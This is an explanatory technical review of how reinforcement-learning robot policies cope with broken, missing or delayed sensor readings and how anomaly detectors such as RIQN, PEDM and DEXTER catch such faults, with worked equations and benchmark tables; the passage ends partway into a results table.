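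### One broken sensor in a running robot

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained agents on five MuJoCo robots for a million steps, with ten random seeds, and then corrupted only the first number in the sensor reading. They fixed it at zero in one test and at five in another. The published version (2024) also includes results for Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5.

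The comparison was a controller that moves the joints in a fixed rhythm and doesn't use sensor readings to choose its movements. With healthy sensors, it did far worse than the best learned agent, which used an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC scored 10,538 on HalfCheetah, against 2,400 for the fixed rhythm, and 4,039 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, against 1,241. The fixed rhythm scored higher only on Swimmer, with 356 against SAC's 240.

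SAC's performance fell steeply under noise and under both sensor failures. Two other learning algorithms, PPO and ARS, also lost reward, but less. The fixed rhythm was unaffected because it doesn't use sensor readings.

The same constant can be mild for one robot and severe for another. Hopper's first number is the height of its torso, which starts at about 1.25, so a reading of zero means the torso is on the floor. HalfCheetah's first number is also a height, but it starts near zero. A reading of five is far outside the normal range for both.

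Raffin and colleagues also trained a SAC agent with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the first sensor. This agent learned to ignore that input and was much more robust to its corruption. They argue that the robots don't need the sensor, since both the fixed rhythm and the noise-trained agent work without it. The ordinary agent learned to depend on it because nothing in training discouraged that.

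A standard result about combining measurements suggests how noise discourages it. Suppose a policy can work out a quantity from the first sensor, with error variance $\sigma^2$, or from the remaining sensors, with an independent error of variance $\tau^2$. The weighted average with the smallest error gives the first sensor the weight

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

If the first sensor is perfect, $w$ is 1 and the policy relies on it completely. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.05$, $w$ drops to about 0.06. If the first sensor then fails and its reading jumps by 5, the estimate moves by only 0.3. Training a neural network on reward has a similar effect, because reacting to noise makes the robot's movements worse, though the network doesn't compute this average explicitly.

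The remedy is limited because a policy that ignores the noisy sensor loses information it needs if no other channel contains it. Noise on one sensor also gives the agent no practice with the failure of another.

### Policies that survive lost readings

Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) found in *Admissable* that training with a randomly chosen sensor missing in each episode isn't enough to make an agent robust. They trained SAC on Hopper, Walker and Ant, whose readings have 11, 17 and 105 channels, and judged each agent by its reward when its most important sensor was missing. On Ant, the agent trained with random choice did very badly on this test. With 105 channels, each one is missing in fewer than 1% of the training episodes, and the average reward over all of them would hide a severe failure caused by losing just one.

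Their alternative practises the damaging failures more often. Every 5,000 steps, they measure the agent's average reward $a_u$ with each sensor $u$ missing, and then choose sensor $u$ with probability

$$p(u) = \frac{1/(a_u - l + \epsilon)}{\sum_v 1/(a_v - l + \epsilon)}$$

where $l$ is a lower bound on the reward and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a robot with three sensors earns 500, 1,000 and 2,000 when each of them is missing, and $l$ is 0, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. This improved the worst-case reward on all three robots, and the gain was larger for robots with more channels. So far Stahlhofen and colleagues have tested only one missing sensor at a time.

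Intermittent sensor outages have received less attention. *MEMBOT* (2025), which proposes a policy with memory for them, reports that few studies have focused on sensor dropout and that most prior work doesn't model outages that are correlated over time. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) tested missing observations on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, which also run in MuJoCo. Success on five hard tasks fell only from 48% to 46% as the rate of missing observations rose from 35% to 70%.

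### Policies that survive late readings

Of these faults, delays now have the most developed remedies. If a reading is three steps old, an agent that also knows its last three actions can in principle work out where the body is now. Random delays make this harder because readings can arrive out of order.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, make the delay constant by having the agent use each reading exactly when the longest possible delay has passed, even if it arrived earlier. With a maximum delay of three steps, the agent at step 10 always uses the reading from step 7 and its own actions from steps 7, 8 and 9. It therefore sometimes ignores fresher data. The table shows its average reward, with ordinary SAC on undelayed readings for comparison.

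| Robot | SAC, no delay | Delay up to 5 steps | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,608 | 5,584 | 4,810 | 3,727 |
| Ant | 3,279 | 3,680 | 2,745 | 1,977 |
| Hopper | 2,435 | 2,174 | 2,301 | 1,347 |
| Walker2d | 3,306 | 2,843 | 2,122 | 1,026 |
| Humanoid | 3,228 | 3,158 | 2,821 | 1,144 |

Ordinary SAC trained with delays of up to 5 steps scored −280 on HalfCheetah, about the same as random actions (−285). On a scale where random actions score 0 and undelayed SAC scores 1, the waiting agent averaged 0.91 for delays of up to 5 steps and 0.81 for up to 10. These averages include a sixth task, an inverted pendulum. Short delays are therefore close to solved on these robots, but the same formula gives an average of about 0.47 for delays of up to 20 steps, a loss of about half the reward.

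Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, use each reading as soon as it arrives. Their agent fills the gaps with predictions from a learned model of the body. When a late reading arrives, the agent inserts it at the step where it belongs and recomputes everything since. On HalfCheetah, the agent scored 4,985 with delays of up to 10 steps and 2,959 with delays of up to 20. An agent that trained without delays and applied the procedure only afterwards scored 2,642 and 1,384. An older method they tested did better with the longer delays, scoring 4,243.

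All of these methods may look better in MuJoCo than they would on a real robot. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out that MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so an old reading and the actions since then determine the current state exactly. A real robot also slips and gets pushed in ways that its past actions don't record. When Karamzade and colleagues added random disturbances to HalfCheetah's actions, the reward fell from 4,985 to 3,400 at the mildest level and to 588 at the strongest, although some of that loss would have occurred without any delay.

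### What the surviving policy doesn't reveal

These remedies work partly because the agent gets information it may not have during a real fault. Stahlhofen and colleagues replace the missing reading with zero and add a flag for each channel that shows whether its reading is missing. In effect, somebody has already detected the fault. Karamzade and colleagues give every reading a timestamp, and Lee and colleagues assume a known maximum delay. Neither the flag nor the timestamp would help against a frozen sensor that keeps sending its last value as if it were new, as PX4's "stuck" position sensor does. None of the three papers includes training on frozen readings.

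Reward is also a poor way to detect sensor faults. The noise-trained SAC agent of Raffin and colleagues could run for months with a dead first sensor, and its reward would hardly change. An operator who watched only the reward would have no reason to replace the sensor. If a second sensor then failed, the agent might fall, because the redundancy that had protected it was already gone. Even when reward does drop, the drop doesn't identify the cause, since a broken sensor, a worn motor and a steeper slope can all slow a robot down.

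Some faults also make a policy fail completely, and the operator then needs to know which sensor to fix. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026), a constant error of 0.3 radians per second in one gyroscope channel stopped a trained four-legged robot from walking in all 16 episodes. The paper's method repairs the faulty reading and leaves the policy unchanged. A separate, simpler model of the policy's behaviour ranks the inputs by how abnormally they influence the actions, and this ranking guides the repair. However, a shove or rough ground can also produce unusual readings when every sensor is working properly.

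## 2021 to 2023: faults switched on mid-episode to test detectors

In 2021, Danesh and Fern used sensor faults to test detectors instead of agents. Each faulty run starts with healthy sensors, then a fault begins at a random step and lasts until the end of the run. A detector fitted to clean runs has to find the change from the readings alone. They concluded that broken sensors are easier to detect than altered physics. That is true for the settings they chose, but some of their faults were strong enough for a simple range check to catch. Other sensor faults have almost no effect on the output of this kind of detector.

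### Seven bodies and eight kinds of change

The benchmark covers CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and four robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D). The robots run in Bullet, an open-source physics engine, rather than MuJoCo. Hopper's readings have 15 channels instead of the 11 in MuJoCo, and Ant's have 28 instead of 105, so scores from the two engines aren't directly comparable.

Danesh and Fern trained one policy per body, recorded 10,000 clean runs with it, and fitted the detectors to those runs. They then recorded 1,000 faulty runs for each of eight kinds of change. Four are sensor faults and four are dynamics changes: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts, such as a longer pole or a weaker engine.

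Danesh and Fern injected the faults while the policy was running. To keep the policy from crashing soon after the onset, they altered at most 20% of an agent's sensor channels, a number they chose after testing the trained policies. They drew a new random subset of channels for each faulty run. The limit is one channel for Acrobot and LunarLander, three for Hopper and HalfCheetah, four for Walker2D and five for Ant.

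CartPole doesn't fit this rule, because 20% of its four channels is less than one. Its reward fell under all four sensor faults, so Danesh and Fern must have altered at least one channel, which is 25%. The README of their released code, *Anomalous RL Environments*, doesn't mention an exception.

### The four sensor faults and their settings

The four sensor faults are noise, shutdown, calibration failure and drift. Noise is a new draw from a normal distribution at every step. A shutdown zeroes the channel for the rest of the run. Calibration failure is Danesh and Fern's name for a gain error, $o_t = k\,s_t$. Drift is a small disturbance that grows during the run.

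| Body | Channels | Noise: mean, standard deviation | Calibration factor $k$ | Drift setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 2, 2 | 10 | 0.005 |
| CartPole | 4 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.0002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0, 1 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Ant | 28 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0, 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.00002 |
| Hopper | 15 | 0, 1 | 1.25 | 0.00002 |
| Walker2D | 22 | 0, 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.00002 |

The faults vary widely in severity. Acrobot's calibration failure multiplies a reading by ten, while HalfCheetah's increases it by a quarter. On Acrobot and CartPole, the noise also has a nonzero mean, so it combines two faults, a constant offset and random scatter.

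The drift setting is less clear. Danesh and Fern describe drift as injected noise of growing magnitude, whereas an engineer would expect a steadily growing offset. If the setting is the growth per step, a Hopper channel would be off by only 0.02 after 1,000 steps. That error seems too small to reduce the robot's reward by a third, as drift did, so the disturbance may grow faster than that.

### What the faults cost in reward

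The next table shows the average reward over 1,000 runs. The last column gives the average reward across the four dynamics changes. Acrobot loses one point per step until it reaches its target height, so its rewards are negative.

| Body | Healthy | Noise | Calibration | Drift | Shutdown | Dynamics changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −79 | −91 | −93 | −99 | −92 | −111 |
| CartPole | 500 | 448 | 424 | 438 | 429 | 409 |
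| LunarLander | 214 | 186 | 148 | 129 | 124 | 104 |
| Ant | 3,297 | 2,172 | 2,190 | 2,186 | 2,195 | 2,009 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,821 | 2,101 | 2,151 | 2,002 | 2,028 | 2,005 |
| Hopper | 2,678 | 1,928 | 1,951 | 1,777 | 1,929 | 1,539 |
| Walker2D | 2,241 | 1,665 | 1,689 | 1,708 | 1,732 | 1,450 |

Sensor faults reduced reward by 10% to 15% on CartPole and by 23% to 34% on the four robots. If these averages come from the benchmark's faulty runs, they include the steps before the fault began, so the loss after that point is larger.

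Judging by CartPole's scores, most of the corrupted channels were probably ones that the policy could do without for a while. If the onset were equally likely at every step and the pole fell right away, the average score would be about 250. With noise it was 448, so in most runs the pole must have stayed up for a long time after the onset. It probably couldn't have done so if the noise had been on its angle, since a standard deviation of 2 radians is 115 degrees.

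Because the test is designed to avoid crashes, it is likely to include few faults in the sensors a policy needs most, even though an operator would most want to know about those faults.

### A detector that predicts the next reading

Danesh and Fern's main detector, a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), learns from clean runs to predict the next reading. It uses a separate neural network for each channel, with a memory layer that carries forward information from earlier readings, and doesn't take the agent's actions as input.

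Each network predicts a distribution of possible values for the next reading instead of a single best guess. It takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input. Given 0.9, for example, it returns the value that the next reading should stay below 90% of the time. Feeding it random numbers between 0 and 1 therefore produces random samples from its learned distribution.

The detector draws $M = 8$ samples from each of $e = 5$ separately trained models and averages their distance from the actual reading:

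$$A_t = \frac{1}{M e} \sum_{i=1}^{M e} \big\lVert o_t - \hat o_t^{(i)} \big\rVert_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all channels. Suppose the detector's four samples for a single channel predict pole angles of 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.4 degrees. If the sensor reads 1.3, the score is (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.05. If the reading drops to zero, the score is 1.3. The healthy reading scores above zero, even though it lies in the middle of the samples, because their spread adds to the score.

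The detector can also predict further ahead. With a horizon of $\Delta = 10$, it starts from the readings up to ten steps ago, predicts the next one, feeds that prediction back in, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Errors can build up, so Danesh and Fern trained the networks partly on their own predictions to limit this.

Both the memory and the five models improved detection. On Acrobot, the average AUROC over all kinds of change was 0.89. It dropped to 0.78 when a fixed window of recent readings replaced the memory, and to 0.82 when a single model replaced the five. Taking more than eight samples did not help.

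They compared RIQN with three simpler detectors. The first averages RIQN's samples at each step before predicting the next one. The second is an ordinary recurrent network that returns a single prediction. The third is a random forest, a set of decision trees that predicts from a window of recent readings.

### Sensor faults scored higher than dynamics changes

All figures in this table are AUROCs for predictions one step ahead.

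| Body | RIQN, sensor faults | RIQN, dynamics changes | Four detectors, sensor faults | Four detectors, dynamics changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| CartPole | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

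Averaged over the four detectors, detection scores were 0.12 to 0.19 higher for sensor faults than for dynamics changes on every body. Dynamics changes also reduced reward more on average, so in this benchmark the more harmful changes were harder to detect.

The four sensor-fault scores for Walker2D were probably printed in reverse order by mistake. They appear as 0.74, 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00, with RIQN first and the random forest last. In the other six environments, RIQN is at or near the top on sensor faults and the random forest scores between 0.78 and 0.84. The Walker2D scores fit that pattern almost perfectly when reversed. Danesh and Fern also write that every individual model scores worse on dynamics changes than on sensor faults in every environment, but RIQN's printed Walker2D scores are 0.74 on sensor faults and 0.87 on dynamics changes. Reversing the row would remove that contradiction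 but create a smaller one for the random forest, with 0.74 against 0.79. The random forest already breaks the rule on Acrobot, with 0.79 against 0.81. The average over the four detectors is the same either way.

RIQN's perfect scores on sensor faults are also hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. Danesh and Fern found that drift was significantly harder to detect than the other sensor faults with one-step predictions, but an average of 1.00 over four faults means that RIQN detected them all almost perfectly. If RIQN averages 0.89 over all eight kinds of change on Acrobot and 0.83 over the four dynamics changes, it should average about 0.95 over the four sensor faults rather than 1.00. The same calculation for Ant also gives 0.95. RIQN would still score higher on sensor faults than on dynamics changes, by 0.11 on Acrobot and 0.16 on Ant.

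### Drift needs a longer horizon

Drift was the one sensor fault for which RIQN clearly gained from predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead. To see roughly why, suppose a channel's error grows by $d$ per step and the detector carries the current error forward into its prediction. The prediction is then off by $\Delta d$ after $\Delta$ steps. In CartPole, where $d = 0.0002$, that is 0.0002 with a horizon of one step and 0.004 with a horizon of 20. The longer horizon helps as long as the detector's ordinary prediction error grows more slowly than this drift error.

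However, Danesh and Fern point out that a horizon of $\Delta$ steps can delay detection by as many steps. Longer horizons also made zeroed channels considerably harder to detect, partly, they explain, because a longer prediction spreads the effect of a sudden fault over many steps. No single horizon suits both faults, so a detector would have to use at least two.

### One alarm in ten clean steps

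Danesh and Fern turned scores into alarms with a cumulative sum, using a threshold of 0.01 and an allowance of 0.0018. Averaged over the detectors, the alarm came about 5 to 6.5 steps after a sensor fault began. The detectors also raised false alarms on roughly 10% of clean steps, and on 18% for CartPole. Danesh and Fern consider this rate far too high for practical use and call for reducing it by orders of magnitude.

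These false alarms make the short delays less impressive. On Ant, RIQN took 4.6 steps to report a sensor fault and raised an alarm on 11% of clean steps. A program that raised alarms at random on 11% of steps would take (1 − 0.11) / 0.11 ≈ 8 steps on average to report the fault. A real detector's alarms tend to cluster, so the comparison is rough, but part of RIQN's apparent speed is probably due to chance.

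Danesh and Fern calculate the AUROC separately for each run, which could explain how a detector with an AUROC near 1.00 raises so many false alarms. A score of 0.5 can be high in a calm run and low in a lively one, so each run could have a threshold that separates its faulty steps from its clean ones even if no single threshold works for all runs.

### A range check on Acrobot and CartPole

Four of Acrobot's six readings are sines and cosines, which can't be larger than 1 or smaller than −1. The benchmark adds noise with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the true value is 0, the noisy reading stays within the possible range with probability

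$$P(-1 \le o_t \le 1) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1-2}{2}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-1-2}{2}\right) = 0.309 - 0.067 \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 76% of the readings are therefore impossible. For a true value of −1 the share is 66%, and for a true value of 1 it is 86%.

A check that scores impossible readings 1 and all others 0 needs no training or neural network, and it would never raise a false alarm on a clean run. With 76% of faulty steps outside the range, its AUROC would be 0.76 + 0.24 / 2 = 0.88. If it kept the alarm on after the first impossible reading, it would catch the fault within three steps about 99% of the time.

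The calibration failure is even easier to catch this way. A cosine multiplied by 10 leaves the range unless its original value is between −0.1 and 0.1, which is true of only about 6% of angles. The check is less useful for Acrobot's two angular velocities because their limits are much wider.

CartPole has no comparable mathematical limit, but an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (0.21 radians) or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. With the benchmark's noise added, about 93% of angle readings for an upright pole would fall outside the angle limit, and 29% of position readings for a centred cart would fall outside the position limit.

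A high AUROC on these faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned how the body moves. But the range check doesn't explain every high score. RIQN also scored close to 1.00 on HalfCheetah, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.12 and the calibration factor is 1.25. There the detector was presumably reacting to how the readings changed from one step to the next.

### What a one-step residual picks up in CartPole

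CartPole's equations are short enough to work out which sensor faults a one-step prediction can reveal. Let $x$ be the cart's position, $v$ its velocity, $\theta$ the pole's angle in radians and $\omega$ its angular velocity, and let $u$ be 1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. For a pole that is nearly upright and moving slowly, the simulator's update is approximately

$$\begin{aligned} x_{t+1} &= x_t + 0.02\,v_t \\ v_{t+1} &= v_t + 0.195\,u_t - 0.014\,\theta_t \\ \theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t + 0.02\,\omega_t \\ \omega_{t+1} &= \omega_t - 0.293\,u_t + 0.316\,\theta_t \end{aligned}$$

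The position $x$ appears only in the first line. A cart in the middle of the track moves exactly like a cart one unit to the right, so the other three readings contain no information about where the cart is.

Now take a detector that has learned these equations perfectly. It inserts the readings, predicts the next ones and calculates the residuals. If a fault adds an error $e_t$ to the position reading, the position residual is

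$$r_{t+1} = (x_{t+1} + e_{t+1}) - (x_t + e_t + 0.02\,v_t) = e_{t+1} - e_t$$

Only the change in the error is left. Fresh noise changes at every step, so its residual keeps fluctuating. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2 \approx 2.8$. A constant offset leaves a residual only at the onset, when the error jumps from 0 to its full size. The noise on CartPole has a mean of 1, which acts as a constant offset, so it also disappears from the residual after the first step.

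The same calculation works for the other channels and faults. The table shows the size of the largest residual in any channel for a cart at $x = 0.1$ with $v = 0.2$, $\theta = 0.01$ (0.6 degrees) and $\omega = 0.1$.

| Fault | At onset | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Position: noise with mean 1, standard deviation 2 | about 2.2 | about 2.8 |
| Position: offset of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position: multiplied by 3 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
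| Position: zeroed | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Angle: offset of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Angle: multiplied by 3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Angle: zeroed | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Angular velocity: multiplied by 3 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Angular velocity: zeroed | 0.1 | 0.29 |

Faults in the angular velocity are easy to detect because every push changes it by about 0.29. If the sensor reads zero after a push, the prediction is wrong by that amount, and this repeats at every step. Positions and angles change slowly. A gain error on the position leaves a residual of $(k-1) \times 0.02\,v$, which vanishes when the cart stands still.

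A zeroed angle produces only a small residual because a good policy keeps the pole almost upright, where the true angle is close to zero. The residual grows as the pole tilts, but by then the policy may already be losing control. Unlike the position, the angle affects another channel, so an offset of 0.05 leaves a lasting residual of 0.016 in the angular velocity.

If a learned model is typically off by 0.01 on clean runs, the zeroed angle's residual of 0.003 is lost among these errors.

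A position offset would also leave the AUROC close to 0.5, and RIQN's memory would help little. The score measures how well each reading fits the previous ones, so only the first faulty step would stand out. After that step, the shifted positions follow each other just as healthy ones do.

The offset can still do harm. A policy that keeps the cart near the centre would steer it until the sensor reads zero, leaving the cart one unit left of the centre. With an offset of 2.5, the cart would run off the end of the track while its readings looked like an ordinary return to the centre.

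The comparison depends just as much on the size of the dynamics changes. CartPole's gravity varied between 9 and 11 instead of the normal 9.8. At an angle of 0.01 radians, even a gravity of 11 changes the next angular velocity by only about 0.0004. The benchmark thus compares noise that produces residuals of 2.8 with a change in physics that produces residuals thousands of times smaller. The altered gravity could well be easier to detect than a position offset, since its effect at least recurs whenever the pole leans. The finding that sensor faults are easier to detect is therefore specific to these faults and severities.

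Danesh and Fern simulated wind in the environments with discrete actions by cancelling a share of the pushes in one direction and strengthening those in the other. In CartPole, a cancelled push gives a residual of 0.29 for a detector that receives the agent's chosen action as input, which makes it as obvious as a dead angular velocity sensor. RIQN doesn't receive the action and has to infer it from the readings.

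### PEDM adds the action

A detector published two years later does receive the action. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. Chobanov (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes how it works step by step:

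1. A neural network takes the current reading and action and returns a mean and a variance for the next reading, which together define a normal distribution.
2. An ensemble of $B$ such networks makes this prediction independently. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random resample of the clean data.
3. Each network draws $K$ samples, called particles, from its distribution.
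4. For each network, PEDM averages the squared differences between its particles and the actual reading.
5. The smallest of these $B$ averages is the anomaly score.

As a formula, with $\hat o^{(b,k)}_{t+1}$ as particle $k$ of network $b$,

$$A_{t+1} = \min_{b}\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \hat o^{(b,k)}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

The score is therefore high only if every network's prediction was poor. Suppose three networks predict pole angles of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.9 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With many particles, a network's average squared difference from the reading is close to the squared error of its mean plus its variance. For a healthy reading of 1.3, the three values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.37, so the score is the smallest, 0.01. Averaging them would give 0.13 because of the third network's bad prediction. If the sensor reads zero, the values are 1.70,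 1.45 and 3.62, and the score rises to 1.45. Haider and colleagues tried several ways to combine the networks and found that the minimum worked best.

Squaring gives faults that leave small residuals even less weight relative to larger ordinary errors. An ordinary error of 0.05 in one channel adds 0.0025 to the score, while CartPole's position gain error of 0.008 adds 0.00006. Unless the channels are on comparable scales, errors in the channel that is hardest to predict can mask a fault in one that is easy to predict.

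According to Nasvytis and colleagues' summary, PEDM and RIQN tied for the best performance on Danesh and Fern's environments. The tie isn't surprising for the sensor faults, because RIQN's published scores on them left almost no room for improvement. For the same reason, the benchmark couldn't show which of the two handles broken sensors better.

Haider and colleagues also built four new test environments with changed dynamics, such as altered gravity or the velocity of all body parts multiplied by a constant. PEDM beat the other detectors on almost all of these, and RIQN did significantly worse. Knowing the action probably helped PEDM, because a change in how a body responds to an action is easier to notice when the action is known. In November 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* still rated PEDM the most robust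 of its baselines that use the action.

### Where PEDM is weak

PEDM uses only the previous step, so the CartPole calculation applies directly, and a constant position offset disappears from its score after the onset. A later experiment by the same group shows a similar weakness with a real displacement rather than a sensor fault. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box, then changed the task in five ways. In one, the box started close to the edge of the table, where it had never been in training.

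PEDM's AUROC for the displaced box was 0.77. A much simpler detector, which only measures how far each reading is from the nearest clean ones, reached 0.83. The physics of a box near the edge is still largely predictable, so PEDM's errors stay low, but the box's position is unusual. When the box was made twenty times heavier, PEDM did slightly better than the simple detector, scoring 0.78 to its 0.76.

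A distance check of this kind could also complement PEDM for sensor offsets. In CartPole, it would flag a position reading of 1 if the cart normally stays within 0.3 of the centre. Once the policy had steered the cart back to a reading near zero, neither detector would flag the position.

Chobanov names two further limits of PEDM. It has no memory, so it is unlikely to work when a single reading doesn't contain everything needed to predict the next one. Noisy sensors are a common example, because an agent has to combine several readings to estimate the true state. RIQN's memory could in theory help it filter out such noise. PEDM also assumes that the next reading follows a normal distribution, which is wrong if, for instance, a wheel either grips or slips.

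Both detectors had only been tested on runs without background sensor noise. This makes weak faults look easier to detect than they would be on a real robot, where even healthy readings produce residuals. The noise faults were also easier to detect because each step's error was independent of the last, which makes the difference $e_{t+1} - e_t$ large.

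## 2024 and 2025: noise that is correlated over time

A detector that predicts one step ahead can easily catch independent noise, because the error changes at every step. Nasvytis and colleagues argued in 2024 that many real faults instead distort a whole series of readings in the same way, as dust or a smudge on a robot's camera lens does. They built a test with this kind of noise, and PEDM, which had tied for first place on Danesh and Fern's benchmark, did little better than guessing on it.

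The objection applies to only part of the earlier work. Danesh and Fern's zeroed channels, gain errors and drift all last from one step to the next, and only their noise fault drew a new random value at each step. The benchmarks lacked random noise whose errors persist over several steps.

### Autoregressive noise

An autoregressive model calculates each new error from earlier ones:

$$e_t = \mu + \phi_1 e_{t-1} + \phi_2 e_{t-2} + \dots + \phi_p e_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

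Here $e_t$ is the error added to the reading, $\mu$ is a constant, $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random draw, and each $\phi$ sets how much of an earlier error carries over. Nasvytis and colleagues use three versions:

- Independent noise: $e_t = \varepsilon_t$
- One-step correlation: $e_t = \phi_1 e_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$
- Two-step correlation: $e_t = \phi_2 e_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$

The next table applies all three to the same made-up random draws, with $\phi = 0.95$, the value in their illustrations. The fresh draws in the correlated versions are scaled down so that all three kinds of noise have a long-run standard deviation of 1.

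| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| One-step | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Two-step | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.3 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Over these eight steps, the one-step noise looks like a constant offset of about 0.8. The two-step noise consists of two independent, slowly varying series, one on the odd steps and one on the even steps. In this run they lie on opposite sides of zero, but in another they could lie close together.

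### A test that changes only the correlation

In the sensor version of the test, called ARNO (Autoregressive Noised Observation), every channel is noisy from the first step. The noise is independent over time at first, then becomes correlated at a random step, at least five steps from either end of the episode, and stays correlated for the rest of it. Nasvytis and colleagues keep the magnitude of the noise constant to test whether a detector can pick up a change in its structure, rather than its sudden appearance.

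The agent trains on independent noise, so it is used to bad readings. The three noise levels are set by how much reward an agent trained under that noise loses compared with one trained without it: about 1% for light noise, 25% for medium and 50% for strong. The noise is injected while the agent acts in CartPole, Acrobot or Reacher, a two-jointed arm in MuJoCo that has to bring its fingertip to a target.

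This design isolates the effect of correlation, but it doesn't closely resemble a dirty lens. A smudge adds error to one sensor, whereas in ARNO the errors stay the same size and all channels change at once.

### What correlation does to a prediction error

Suppose a sensor measures a quantity that never changes, and a detector predicts that the next reading will equal the last one. As with CartPole's position, the residual is the difference between two neighbouring errors. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and neighbouring errors have correlation $\rho_1$, then

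$$\operatorname{Var}(e_{t+1} - e_t) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho_1\sigma^2 = 2(1-\rho_1)\,\sigma^2$$

Independent noise has $\rho_1 = 0$, so the error variance is $2\sigma^2$. With a one-step correlation of 0.95, it falls to $0.1\sigma^2$. A detector that flags high scores would therefore rate the sensor as healthier after the fault than before. With two-step correlation, consecutive noise values are still uncorrelated, so the variance stays at $2\sigma^2$ and the fault does not change the size of the errors.

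A trained network doesn't have to trust the last reading completely. If it has learned that the quantity usually lies near some average, it can predict that average plus a share $w$ of the last reading's deviation from it. For a quantity that always equals the average, the error variance is then

$$(1 + w^2 - 2w\rho_1)\,\sigma^2$$

With $w = 1$ this is the earlier result. With $w = 0$ it is $\sigma^2$ for all three kinds of noise, so even one-step correlation has no effect. If a quantity is known to be constant, the best $w$ is 0, because the last reading adds only noise.

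### How DEXTER works

Nasvytis and colleagues therefore built a detector that looks at several readings together and makes no prediction. DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) works as follows:

1. It cuts the clean runs into windows of ten readings.
2. For each channel in each window, it computes a long list of statistics with tsfresh, a software library for time series. They include the minimum, median and number of peaks, the correlation between readings a few steps apart, and measures of the frequencies in the signal.
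3. It fits an isolation forest to each channel's statistics.
4. During a new run, it computes the same statistics for the last ten readings at every step, gets one anomaly score per channel from the forests, and averages the scores.

An isolation forest is a set of random decision trees. Each tree splits a sample of clean windows by repeatedly picking a statistic and a random cut-off between that statistic's smallest and largest values. Splitting stops when every window stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A new window then passes down the same trees. Unusual windows tend to be separated from the rest after few splits, so a short path means a high anomaly score.

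Suppose five clean windows have neighbour correlations of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Separating the middle one from the others takes three random cuts on average, and separating the one at 0.1 takes about 2.1. A new window with a correlation of 0.5 falls on the same side of every cut as the one at 0.1, so it also takes about 2.1 cuts and gets a high score. A window at 0.9 would get the same score, because the trees never cut outside the range of the clean data.

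Unusually low values are just as easy to isolate as high ones, which matters because correlation makes some statistics smaller. For a constant quantity, the variance of the ten readings in a window averages $\sigma^2$ under independent noise, but about $0.17\sigma^2$ under one-step correlation and $0.60\sigma^2$ under two-step correlation.

A second version, DEXTER+C, subtracts the average clean-run score from each score, keeps a running sum of the differences, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues choose the threshold so that 1% of clean episodes should trigger a false alarm. However, the published procedure lets the sum fall below zero during calibration but not during detection. If the clean sums behave like a random walk, the actual false-alarm rate would be about 2%.

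### DEXTER leads in 17 of 18 cases

The table gives the AUROCs for sensor noise at the three noise levels.

| Body and correlation | PEDM: light | medium | strong | DEXTER: light | medium | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
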